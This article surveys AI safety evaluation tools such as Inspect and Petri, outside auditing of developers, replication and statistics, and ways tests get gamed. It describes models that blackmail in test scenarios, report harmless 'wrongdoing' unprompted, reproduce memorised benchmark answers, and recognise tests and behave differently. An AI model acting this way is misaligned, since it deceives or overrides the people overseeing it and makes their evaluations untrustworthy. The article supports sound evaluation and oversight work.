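# Open and Closed AI Safety Evaluation Tools, and the Oversight of AI Auditors

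## What a safety evaluation is made of and who carries it out

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents. Evaluators care most about abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and about bad behaviour such as deceiving the people in charge of the model. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these tests on their own models, and a small number of non-profit groups, private firms and government institutes also run them.

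A test's evaluation tooling consists of its software, questions, scoring rules and records. Some of this tooling is free for anyone to download, some is shared among a few organisations, and some never leaves the company or institute that produced it. The debate is mainly about which parts of the tooling should be public and who checks the testers. These questions are hard to separate, because an outsider who cannot see the tooling cannot repeat the test and has to trust the tester.

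### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a person with little laboratory training grow a dangerous pathogen. Evaluators use the term "uplift" for the ability to do harm that the model gives this person beyond what they could already get from sources such as an internet search.

The question is too vague to test as it stands. The first step is to define exactly what the test will measure and what it will leave out, according to *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is made up of testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The developer might ask biologists which step beginners most often fail at, and decide to test whether the model can find the mistake in a written laboratory protocol. However, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry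 body of leading developers, points out that questions about pathogens may measure only general knowledge of microbiology, which falls far short of the ability to make a weapon.

Biologists then write the test items, each a question, task or scenario for the model. The network recommends splitting the items into three separate sets: two to five for a first look at the model's answers, 70–80% for trying out prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. With 200 items, the sets could contain 5, 145 and 50. Evaluators who skip the split end up adjusting their prompts on the same items they use for the final score, which the network counts among the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

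The software that runs the test, called a harness, presents each item to the model, gives the model any tools it may use and records what it does. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a widely used free harness. The evaluators also decide how to word the instructions, how long the model may reason, whether its safeguards stay on and how many attempts it gets. These settings can change the result a great deal. A model that solves a certain kind of problem one time in five will score about 20% with one attempt per problem, but about 89% if it gets ten independent attempts and any success counts. Both scores are correct, but readers need to know the number of attempts to interpret them.

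The harness logs every prompt, answer and tool call, ideally with the exact model version and settings. A grader then scores the logs. For multiple-choice questions, an answer key is enough. For free-text answers, the grader is often a second AI model working from a written rubric, and the network advises evaluators to compare its scores with human scores on a sample. Somebody should also read the logs, because an average score can hide problems. Models sometimes search for the answers online or find a solution file left in the test environment. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

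The next step is to report the result. Suppose the model gets 30 of the 50 final items right. Its score is 60%, but with so few items the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points in each direction. If the developer had decided beforehand that 70% would count as dangerous, this result does not establish whether the model reaches that threshold.

The release decision depends on more than the score. In the safety frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, the developer first assesses whether the model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Internal teams carry out both stages. Outsiders may contribute evidence, but the company decides whether to release the model.

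### Which parts can be open

Seven parts of this process can be open or closed, and each is useful to an outsider in a different way.

| Part | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Harness | Look for bugs, and run other tests under the same conditions |
| Test items | Judge whether they measure the stated ability |
| Graders | Score the same answers again |
| Prompting methods | Judge whether the evaluators got the model's best performance |
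| Logs | Look for cheating, refusals and scoring mistakes |
| Results | Compare models, and compare a score with the developer's own threshold |
| Contract terms | Learn what the evaluator had no right to test or publish |

A developer could run a free public harness on secret questions, share the grading rubric with two trusted partners and publish a single percentage. Calling that evaluation "open" or "closed" would be misleading, because some of its parts are public and others are not. Repeating a test exactly requires access to most of its parts. The Frontier Model Forum mentions the exact prompts, the scoring rubrics and a near-identical version of the model, and concedes that outsiders often have trouble getting them.

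A single part of an evaluation can be partly open. Evaluators can publish the questions and keep only the answers private, which reduces contamination, where test items or their answers get into a model's training data. Evaluators can also choose whether to publish the scoring formula. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which everyone knows what kinds of task a test covers, but the weight of each ability in the final score is hidden.

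Publishing some test items would defeat their purpose. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, described one such case in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody had yet made public. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Once that information is public, the software's maker can fix the flaw, and the item becomes like any other based on a known flaw.

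Contract terms are probably the part of an evaluation that outsiders see least. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI developers, found that evaluators almost always work under confidential agreements, negotiated case by case, that set the scope of the test, the evaluators' access and their right to publish. Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside testers without naming them. Developers do sometimes disclose details. When Anthropic brought six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, into its offices in October 2026, it disclosed that it could require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

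Safety evaluation tools can be open or closed regardless of whether the model is. A company can release a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and still keep its safety tests private. Anyone can also run a public test on a closed model through the developer's ordinary interface. Brundage and colleagues call this black-box access, where the tester sees only what goes in and what comes out. Deeper tests may need access to the model's written reasoning, internal activity or training data, which developers rarely grant.

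### Evaluation, audit and assurance

People often use "evaluation" and "audit" interchangeably, and METR has had to correct them. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it let the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, evaluate several early versions. The evaluators could not train the model further and never had access to the final version. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

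An audit is an outside party's check of a company's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public evidence. A later METR review comes closer to this. Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, and METR reviewed the company's methods, test results, information about how people were using the models, and descriptions of the safeguards. METR was assessing Anthropic's argument about its models, with the models themselves serving as evidence. Brundage and colleagues place this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, where the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. They also write that auditing in the full sense they propose does not exist yet, so this example is borderline.

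Assurance is the broader work of giving other people justified confidence in a system. For example, an insurer that covers a business built on someone else's model can't practically test that model itself. AIUC, an AI insurance company, has therefore proposed an underwriting standard that takes into account whether a model has passed an audit, so that businesses using audited models could get better terms. The insurer considers the audit along with whatever else it knows about the business.

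This vocabulary is not settled. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying as closely related practices, and Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for the study of companies as well as models. US bills and laws have added the term "independent verification organization" (IVO) for a recognised private body that assesses AI developers. Those bills and laws would determine who accredits IVOs. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) expect that an IVO could be anything from an established firm to a single consultant.

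### Who does the testing

Developers have the models, the computing power and the largest teams, while outside evaluators generally have far fewer resources. The Frontier Model Forum gives three reasons for a developer to bring in outside evaluators anyway: they can confirm its results, try methods its staff did not think of, and supply expertise it lacks.

METR is the best known of the non-profits. It has historically measured what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to autonomous AI research, and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Other non-profits are more specialised. SecureBio, for instance, assesses biological risks, and Transluce concentrates on tests of a model's internal workings.

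Companies such as EquiStamp and Scale AI sell evaluation as a service or build tests for others to use. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. Large consultancies have begun to enter the market. Accenture, for example, has partnered with Anthropic to set up a full evaluation practice.

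Government institutes vary widely. The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of a government department, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. Its American counterpart, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It belongs to the Commerce Department, though its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) called the centre "tiny" and reported that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

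The field is small. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised non-profits and government institutes had "only a few hundred full-time employees" working on the most advanced models. This appears to be the latest published total, but it is a rough one based on public staff figures, and it leaves out the developers' own teams. More recent figures for single organisations do not suggest rapid growth. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* listed 31 people at METR and 19 at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. By August 2026 METR had 35, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. METR was offering up to $503,000 a year, and its founder, Beth Barnes, said that the shortage was of people, not money. The six METR employees now working inside Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's staff.

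Estimates for the wider AI assurance market are much larger. The UK government's 2024 study of that market, which *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing (2026)* cites, found 524 firms and more than 12,500 employees in Britain alone. Only 84 of those firms specialised in AI assurance, and the category includes far more than tests for dangerous abilities, so we can't assume that all 12,500 employees could start testing frontier models next year. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the right skills to staff the stricter schemes now before US legislators, one of which would require independent risk evaluations of models roughly every four months.

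The people who do have the skills often have little time to use them. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model before its release instead of weeks. Several groups may have to share one connection to the model with a cap on its use, which rules out large tests. Developers set these limits, and Kalkar and colleagues write that developers largely control what outsiders assess, who does the work, who pays and what becomes public. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the stronger claim that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. "Entirely" seems too strong, because the UK institute is a public body and publishes some of its findings. But the institute, too, can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to provide it.

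## How open tools let outsiders check a result

Anyone with an account can test a released model, but building a test from scratch takes a lot of work. Free public tools save much of that work. They also let a person who doubts a published score see how the testers got it and rerun the test.

### Inspect and Petri

The UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, released Inspect in 2024. The open-source licence lets anyone read, use and change the code. The OECD's *Inspect*, an entry in its catalogue of AI tools, lists ready-made components for writing prompts, giving a model tools, holding a conversation over several turns and having a second model grade the answers. The institute intended Inspect for start-ups, academics, developers and other governments, and hoped that a shared tool would lead them to test models consistently. Users still decide what to test, and they supply their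 own test items or download someone else's.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates more of the job. The researcher writes a "seed instruction", which describes in ordinary language a situation and a behaviour to look for. For example, the researcher might test whether a model that oversees a company's email will use blackmail to protect its goals. Another AI model then plans and runs the test. Anthropic calls this model the auditor, although it carries out an evaluation, not an audit. It plays the users, invents tools for the model under test and makes up the results when that model uses them. If the model under test searches the inbox, the auditor model writes the emails that come back. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else.

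When the conversation ends, a judge model scores the transcript from 0 to 1 on traits such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers can then go straight to the worst transcripts. Petri runs many seeds in parallel, so a researcher can try out an idea with a few minutes of hands-on work.

Anthropic's first trial tested 14 models with 111 seeds. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Readers might reasonably be suspicious when a company's own model comes first in its test, and Anthropic described the results as very provisional. But because the code and seeds are public, a sceptic can replace the judge with another company's model and check whether the ranking holds.

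Anthropic said it gave Petri away because no single organisation can examine all the ways AI systems might fail. It wanted other researchers to improve Petri's scoring and write new scenarios. Anthropic presumably benefits too, since it has used Petri on every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. The UK institute used a pre-release version to build tests for Sonnet 4.5, and later made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models are inclined to sabotage AI research.

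Version 2 followed in January 2026. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes 70 new seeds, for a total of 181, and changes that make the conversations look more like ordinary use, since models may behave better when they recognise a test. Version 3, later in 2026, split the software so that users can alter the auditor model and the model under test separately, and came with an add-on called Dish. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, the add-on tests a model inside a real coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, with the agent's usual system prompt and tools.

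The third version also connected Petri to Bloom, another of Anthropic's open tools. Petri users normally have to write the seeds themselves, but with Bloom, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, they only describe a behaviour, such as self-preservation, and the software generates the seeds and scoring criteria before Petri runs the tests. This saves effort, but AI models now write the questions, conduct the conversations and mark the results, so it is more important that a person reads the transcripts.

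At the same time, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation non-profit, where it joined Inspect and another tool called Scout. Anthropic said Petri should be independent of any AI developer so that people across the industry would accept its results as neutral. The transfer means Anthropic no longer controls future versions of a tool that is used to judge it. But Anthropic's staff and fellows wrote most of the original scenarios, and outsiders who worry about that can read them.

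### What an outsider can check

The most obvious check is to rerun the test, but that takes more than the code. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the Canadian government published on behalf of the AAIMES Network, the international network of testing bodies, asks evaluators to disclose the model's exact version, system prompt and temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are). If a second model graded the answers, a rerun also needs that model's version and instructions.

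Small differences in software can also matter. Meridian Labs moved Petri to a new code repository for version 3 and kept the version 2 code separately, so anyone checking the January 2026 scores needs the older code. A later update let users add text to the judge's instructions, and the added text could change a model's score even if the model stayed the same.

The developer also has to keep the tested model available. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent replication needs stable access to the same model, even after the developer has replaced it. If the developer withdraws the model, outsiders can't repeat the test exactly, even if all the tools are public.

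Petri's auditor model generates its messages as the conversation unfolds, so two runs of the same seed instruction will produce different conversations. A rerun can therefore confirm the average score but not each individual result. Outsiders can also check a result with less compute by scoring the existing transcripts again with a different judge model. If the scores change a lot, the original result depended heavily on the choice of judge.

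As a check on results in Petri 2.0, Anthropic ran each of the 181 seeds twice, once with its own auditor model and once with one from OpenAI, which produced 362 transcripts for each model under test. Judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then scored every transcript, for 1,086 scores per model. Using judges from three companies makes it harder for one judge's preference for its own maker's models to decide the ranking. However, each seed ran only once with each auditor model, and the three judges could still miss the same problems.

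An outsider who can read the grader's code can see what counts toward the score. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 100 dangerous requests. The model refuses 50 and complies with 20, and the other 30 come back blank because the connection failed. A grader that treats blanks as refusals will report a refusal rate of 80%. Excluding the blanks, the rate is 50 out of 70, or 71%. An outsider could quickly find this error using the code and logs, but could not detect it from the published percentage alone.

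Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 contained a similar mistake. The report used a survey of staff to argue that Anthropic's models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. It still agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR had access to some non-public material as well as the report.

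Test items can also be faulty if they measure something other than what was intended. Changing a single feature of a scenario and running it again can reveal this. Anthropic did this with scenarios in which a model doing routine office work at a fictional company finds evidence of wrongdoing. Some models tried to report the company even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the models were following the conventions of a familiar story more than weighing harm. GPT-5's whistleblowing score also fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05 when the researchers removed the instructions that gave it freedom to act on its own. Anyone can challenge an item in Petri's library by making similar changes.

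After Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, several models scored lower for taking drastic action that nobody had asked for. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the temptations to act, which now came later and among mundane material. The apparent improvement in behaviour was therefore partly a result of the new scenario design.

Finally, outsiders can build on public code. Petri runs on Inspect, and its users can read their transcripts in Inspect's viewer. Bloom relies on Petri's auditor and judge. Researchers can therefore test a new idea without writing a harness first, and Anthropic invited them to contribute new seeds to the shared library. But a mistake in Inspect could affect every tool built on it, although more people could also notice it.

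### Comparing one score with another

Two developers can report scores on the same test but run it with different settings, such as the number of attempts. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders also need to know whether the developer tested a specially trained variant of the model, and that developers can pick their best runs. Unless the developers disclose all this, a reader can't tell how much of the gap between two scores comes from the models.

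Running both models through one public harness removes many of these differences, but choices in the shared setup may still suit one model better than another. For the Petri 2.0 comparison, Anthropic switched off extended reasoning in its own and OpenAI's models to draw out a wider range of behaviour. The results may not hold with reasoning switched on. Anthropic also warns that Petri's scores are useful mainly for comparing models with each other. A deception score of 0.05 has no fixed meaning because it depends on how many of the seeds give a model a chance to deceive.

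Even in a fair setup, chance affects the score. The AAIMES Network gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. Those questions are only a sample of the ones evaluators could have asked, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 89%. By the same method, a rival model that got 87 right would have an interval of about 79% to 92%, so the two intervals would mostly overlap.

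It is better to look at the gap between the two models directly, because their intervals can overlap even when one model is better. The gap's margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17/100 + 0.87 × 0.13/100), or about 10 percentage points, so the rival could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points worse to 14 points better. Two equally good models would differ by 4 points or more in about half of such comparisons. It would take a little over 600 questions for the gap between the same two percentages to exceed its margin of error.

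This calculation treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. If both models took the same 100 questions and the evaluators publish the results for each question, a reader can make a sharper comparison by looking only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. In the best case for the rival, it got everything right that the first model did, plus four more. But if two equally good models differed on four questions, one of them would get all four right one time in eight. So even in that case, the rival's 87 is only weak evidence that it is the better model.

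### What a public tool leaves closed

Anthropic ran its first Petri tests through the models' public interfaces, so outsiders can repeat them. Outsiders can't test unreleased models this way. Charnock and colleagues point out that even when a model has been released, the safeguards around the commercial version can hide a dangerous ability from an evaluator. Evaluators can avoid this problem only if the company gives them a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

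Outsiders also need enough time with a model to check a result. Apollo Research and the UK institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute already had Petri, but having the tool did not give it more time.

Some of the most important questions are about the company and can't be answered by testing a model. One is whether a developer would notice if the AI agents working inside it started to misbehave. In August 2026 Anthropic published a second risk report of 186 pages. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one of the main changes was that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

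METR reviewed that part of the report in October, using Anthropic's internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they were right, a careful reader of the public report would have judged the monitoring too favourably, and open tools would not have corrected the error.

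Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they still relied on Anthropic's account of itself. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it did neither.

The public and private versions of the same risk report also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public version put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is consistent with 1.97, but most readers would probably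 have imagined a lower number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Whether to trust findings that nobody else can check

These cases support the argument that public transparency cannot replace confidential access. Companies will not publish everything relevant to risk, and some of what they withhold changes the conclusion about how risky a system is. An outsider who sees the withheld information can correct a misleading public account. Charnock and colleagues accept that wider access could leak trade secrets or information useful to attackers. They think companies can manage this with methods common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading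 rooms.

When only one outsider can check a result, everyone else has to take that outsider's word for it. METR's largest piece of work at Anthropic shows how serious this problem can be. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people studied whether AI was accelerating the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

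METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic said it meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it. The reason is commercial, but it may also be about safety, since many people who worry about AI don't want every company to accelerate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

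Redactions sometimes matter less. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR compared the redacted and unredacted drafts and found the redactions justified on balance. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers learn from such a statement whether the hidden material would have changed the reviewer's mind, though they still have to believe the reviewer.

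In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that evaluators should publish their evidence and methods. She accepts that other scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she does not want them to have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions as well. Publishing lets readers tell which evaluators are competent and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. It also lets rival developers learn from each other's safety work, which they find difficult to do in private.

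Cotra concedes that full transparency is not achievable. METR published an appendix on methods with its report on a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but did not release its prompts or code. Even an evaluator committed to openness may therefore publish work that others can assess but not rerun.

Her distinction between honesty and judgement applies to the November assessment, since a reader can believe METR is honest and still wonder whether it read the evidence correctly. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and its team was not unanimous about the conclusion. Readers can examine the part that rests on benchmark scores. METR's main estimate was that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI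 Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers.

A speed-up of 1.1 would be barely noticeable, while one of 2.9 would mean nearly three years of progress in one year. METR relied partly on evidence the public cannot see for its estimate of about two and for its rough guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. Unless Anthropic publishes that evidence, the most direct way to test METR's reading of it would be for a second team to repeat the work with the same access.

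## How published tests come to be gamed

Gaming a test means raising a model's score without a matching improvement in the ability or behaviour the test measures. Developers sometimes do it on purpose, but it can also happen by accident, and models have started doing it themselves. Publishing a test makes most kinds of gaming easier. The best evidence comes from tests of coding, medicine and chat, but safety tests can be gamed in the same ways.

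### Test answers in the training data

Contamination can happen without the developer's knowledge, because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text that may include the test. A model may then reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out.

A simple formula gives the size of the effect. Let p be the model's true skill, meaning the share of items it would get right without any leak. Let c be the share of items that leaked, and m the model's success rate on those. Then:

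score = (1 − c)p + cm

If a model's true skill is 60%, but a fifth of the test items have leaked and it gets 95% of those right, it scores 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%. The gain is the share of items leaked times the gap between the model's accuracy on those items and its true skill, so weaker models gain more. The same leak would lift a model from 30% to 43%, but one at 90% by only a point. Contamination therefore makes weak models look closer to strong ones than they are. This calculation holds if the leaked items are about as hard as the others.

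SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that OpenAI released in 2024, is a well-documented case. Each of its 500 tasks is a real problem from an open-source Python project whose public history includes the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only the ID number to do this for one task. This showed that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how much that had raised their scores.

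There was also some evidence of an effect on scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them needed a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly require. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the setting from a later version of the software.

Engineers then checked 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws, such as tests that reject correct solutions, in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark). A model that solved every other task would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Near that ceiling, a model that has memorized the original fix has a large advantage, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

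Test creators can add a "canary string", a unique run of characters that helps AI developers filter the test out of their training data. The string also helps outsiders detect a leak, since a model that can reproduce it was probably trained on a file containing it. But copies of the questions on other websites may not include the string.

In safety testing, contamination can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is. Leaked answers to questions about pathogens would make it look more dangerous, which few developers would want, while a leaked test of good behaviour could make it look safer.

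### Training for the test

A developer can also raise a score by training on questions that resemble the test. The AAIMES Network warns that developers can use a published test to generate new training questions, and a canary string would not catch those.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of training on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models publicly by users' votes. Users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They write new questions every day, so developers can't simply memorise a fixed set, but a developer that runs its own model for the site receives every question users put to that model. The paper estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third.

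To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained versions of one model with the same training budget but different shares of Arena data. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons on a related test, ArenaHard, while the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited, which suggests that much of the gain was specific to this style of question.

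LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard is a different test, with 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. The objection is fair, and the experiment does not prove that a model would climb the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two tests, but it might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena questions.

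Training on what people ask can also make a model more useful, so it is hard to distinguish gaming from improvement. Safety tests have the same problem. Petri's 181 scenarios are public, so a developer could train a model to behave well in all of them. Outsiders could not tell from the score whether the model would also behave well in other situations.

### Reporting the best of many attempts

A developer that tests many versions of a model and reports only the best one is partly selecting for luck.

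Suppose a developer has 20 variants that are all equally good, and that each score has an independent random error with a standard error of 5 percentage points. That is about what a 100-question test gives. On average, the highest of the 20 scores will be:

true score + 1.87 × standard error

The multiplier of 1.87 is the average value of the largest of 20 random draws from a standard normal distribution. Here the best score is about 9 points too high, so a group of models that each have a true score of 60% would produce a headline figure of about 69%. The multiplier is 0.56 for two variants and 2.25 for 50, so most of the distortion comes from the first few extra attempts. If all the variants answer the same questions, their random errors are partly correlated and the distortion is smaller.

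On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer looking for reassurance would report the lowest score instead. By the same calculation, that score would be about 9 points too low.

Developers have been able to do this on Chatbot Arena. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected random comparisons from the site and identified 27 private models that Meta was testing shortly before it released Llama 4. They also found 10 from Google. Developers could see how their private models scored and then choose which one to release.

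The researchers could not see Meta's private scores, so they ran their own experiment. They submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models ranked between them. They also submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error, about 20 points for each score. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer that reports its best score takes advantage of this kind of error.

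LMArena's argument about the size of the effect is stronger. It calculated that a developer would gain only about 11 points by testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. This fits the formula above if the standard error is about 5 Arena points. Singh and colleagues got much larger gains in their simulations, but LMArena pointed out that those gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the variants' scores would spread. When variants differ in quality, some of the gain is also genuine, because the developer has found its best model. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its product.

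Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers may still test several private variants. If a model's votes come from before its release, the site now marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This should remove most of the luck, but developers keep their advantage in training data because Arena still gives them conversation data from their private tests.

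### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness can arise without a leak. A model might detect a test because it has memorized the published scenario, or because the situation looks artificial.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. They gave each model 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about where each came from. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and the maximum is 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones, so models released since may well do better still.

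The researchers asked the models directly, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted. The models also tended to find conversations written by Claude more natural than those written by GPT or Gemini models, by enough to change the ranking. Most importantly for the debate about openness, many of the test transcripts came from well-known public benchmarks, so the study can't show how much of the recognition came from memory of published items and how much from their style.

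Models rarely write that they might be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six models and found that more than 93% of each model's responses expressed no awareness of being tested. Yet a simple classifier could distinguish tests from real use based on the models' internal activity. The models may not have used this difference, but evaluators who count only what a model writes will probably underestimate how well it could recognize tests.

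It is less clear whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes tests of AI models controlling simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may have made it more careful, or the most obviously artificial scenarios may have been the easiest to handle safely. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct response, but it still followed the operator's instruction.

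Researchers can get better evidence by changing what they tell the model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models with 200 harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 18% of the plain requests, 13% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and 12% when the prompt stressed that the situation was real. Because both additions lowered compliance, the models may simply become more cautious when a prompt suggests that the answer matters, rather than behave better because they are being observed.

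A model's awareness that it is being tested can make a result unusable even if it has no effect on the model's behaviour. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Claude 4.6 voiced this awareness so often in Apollo Research's tests that Apollo concluded the tests could not give reliable evidence about the model's alignment.

Anthropic tried to reduce the problem in Petri 2.0. The company added a second AI model that reads each message from Petri's auditor model before the model under test sees it, and requests a rewrite if the message seems implausible. Staff also rewrote the scenarios by hand, adding specific names and background details, removing phrases that stressed a lack of oversight, and making opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious.

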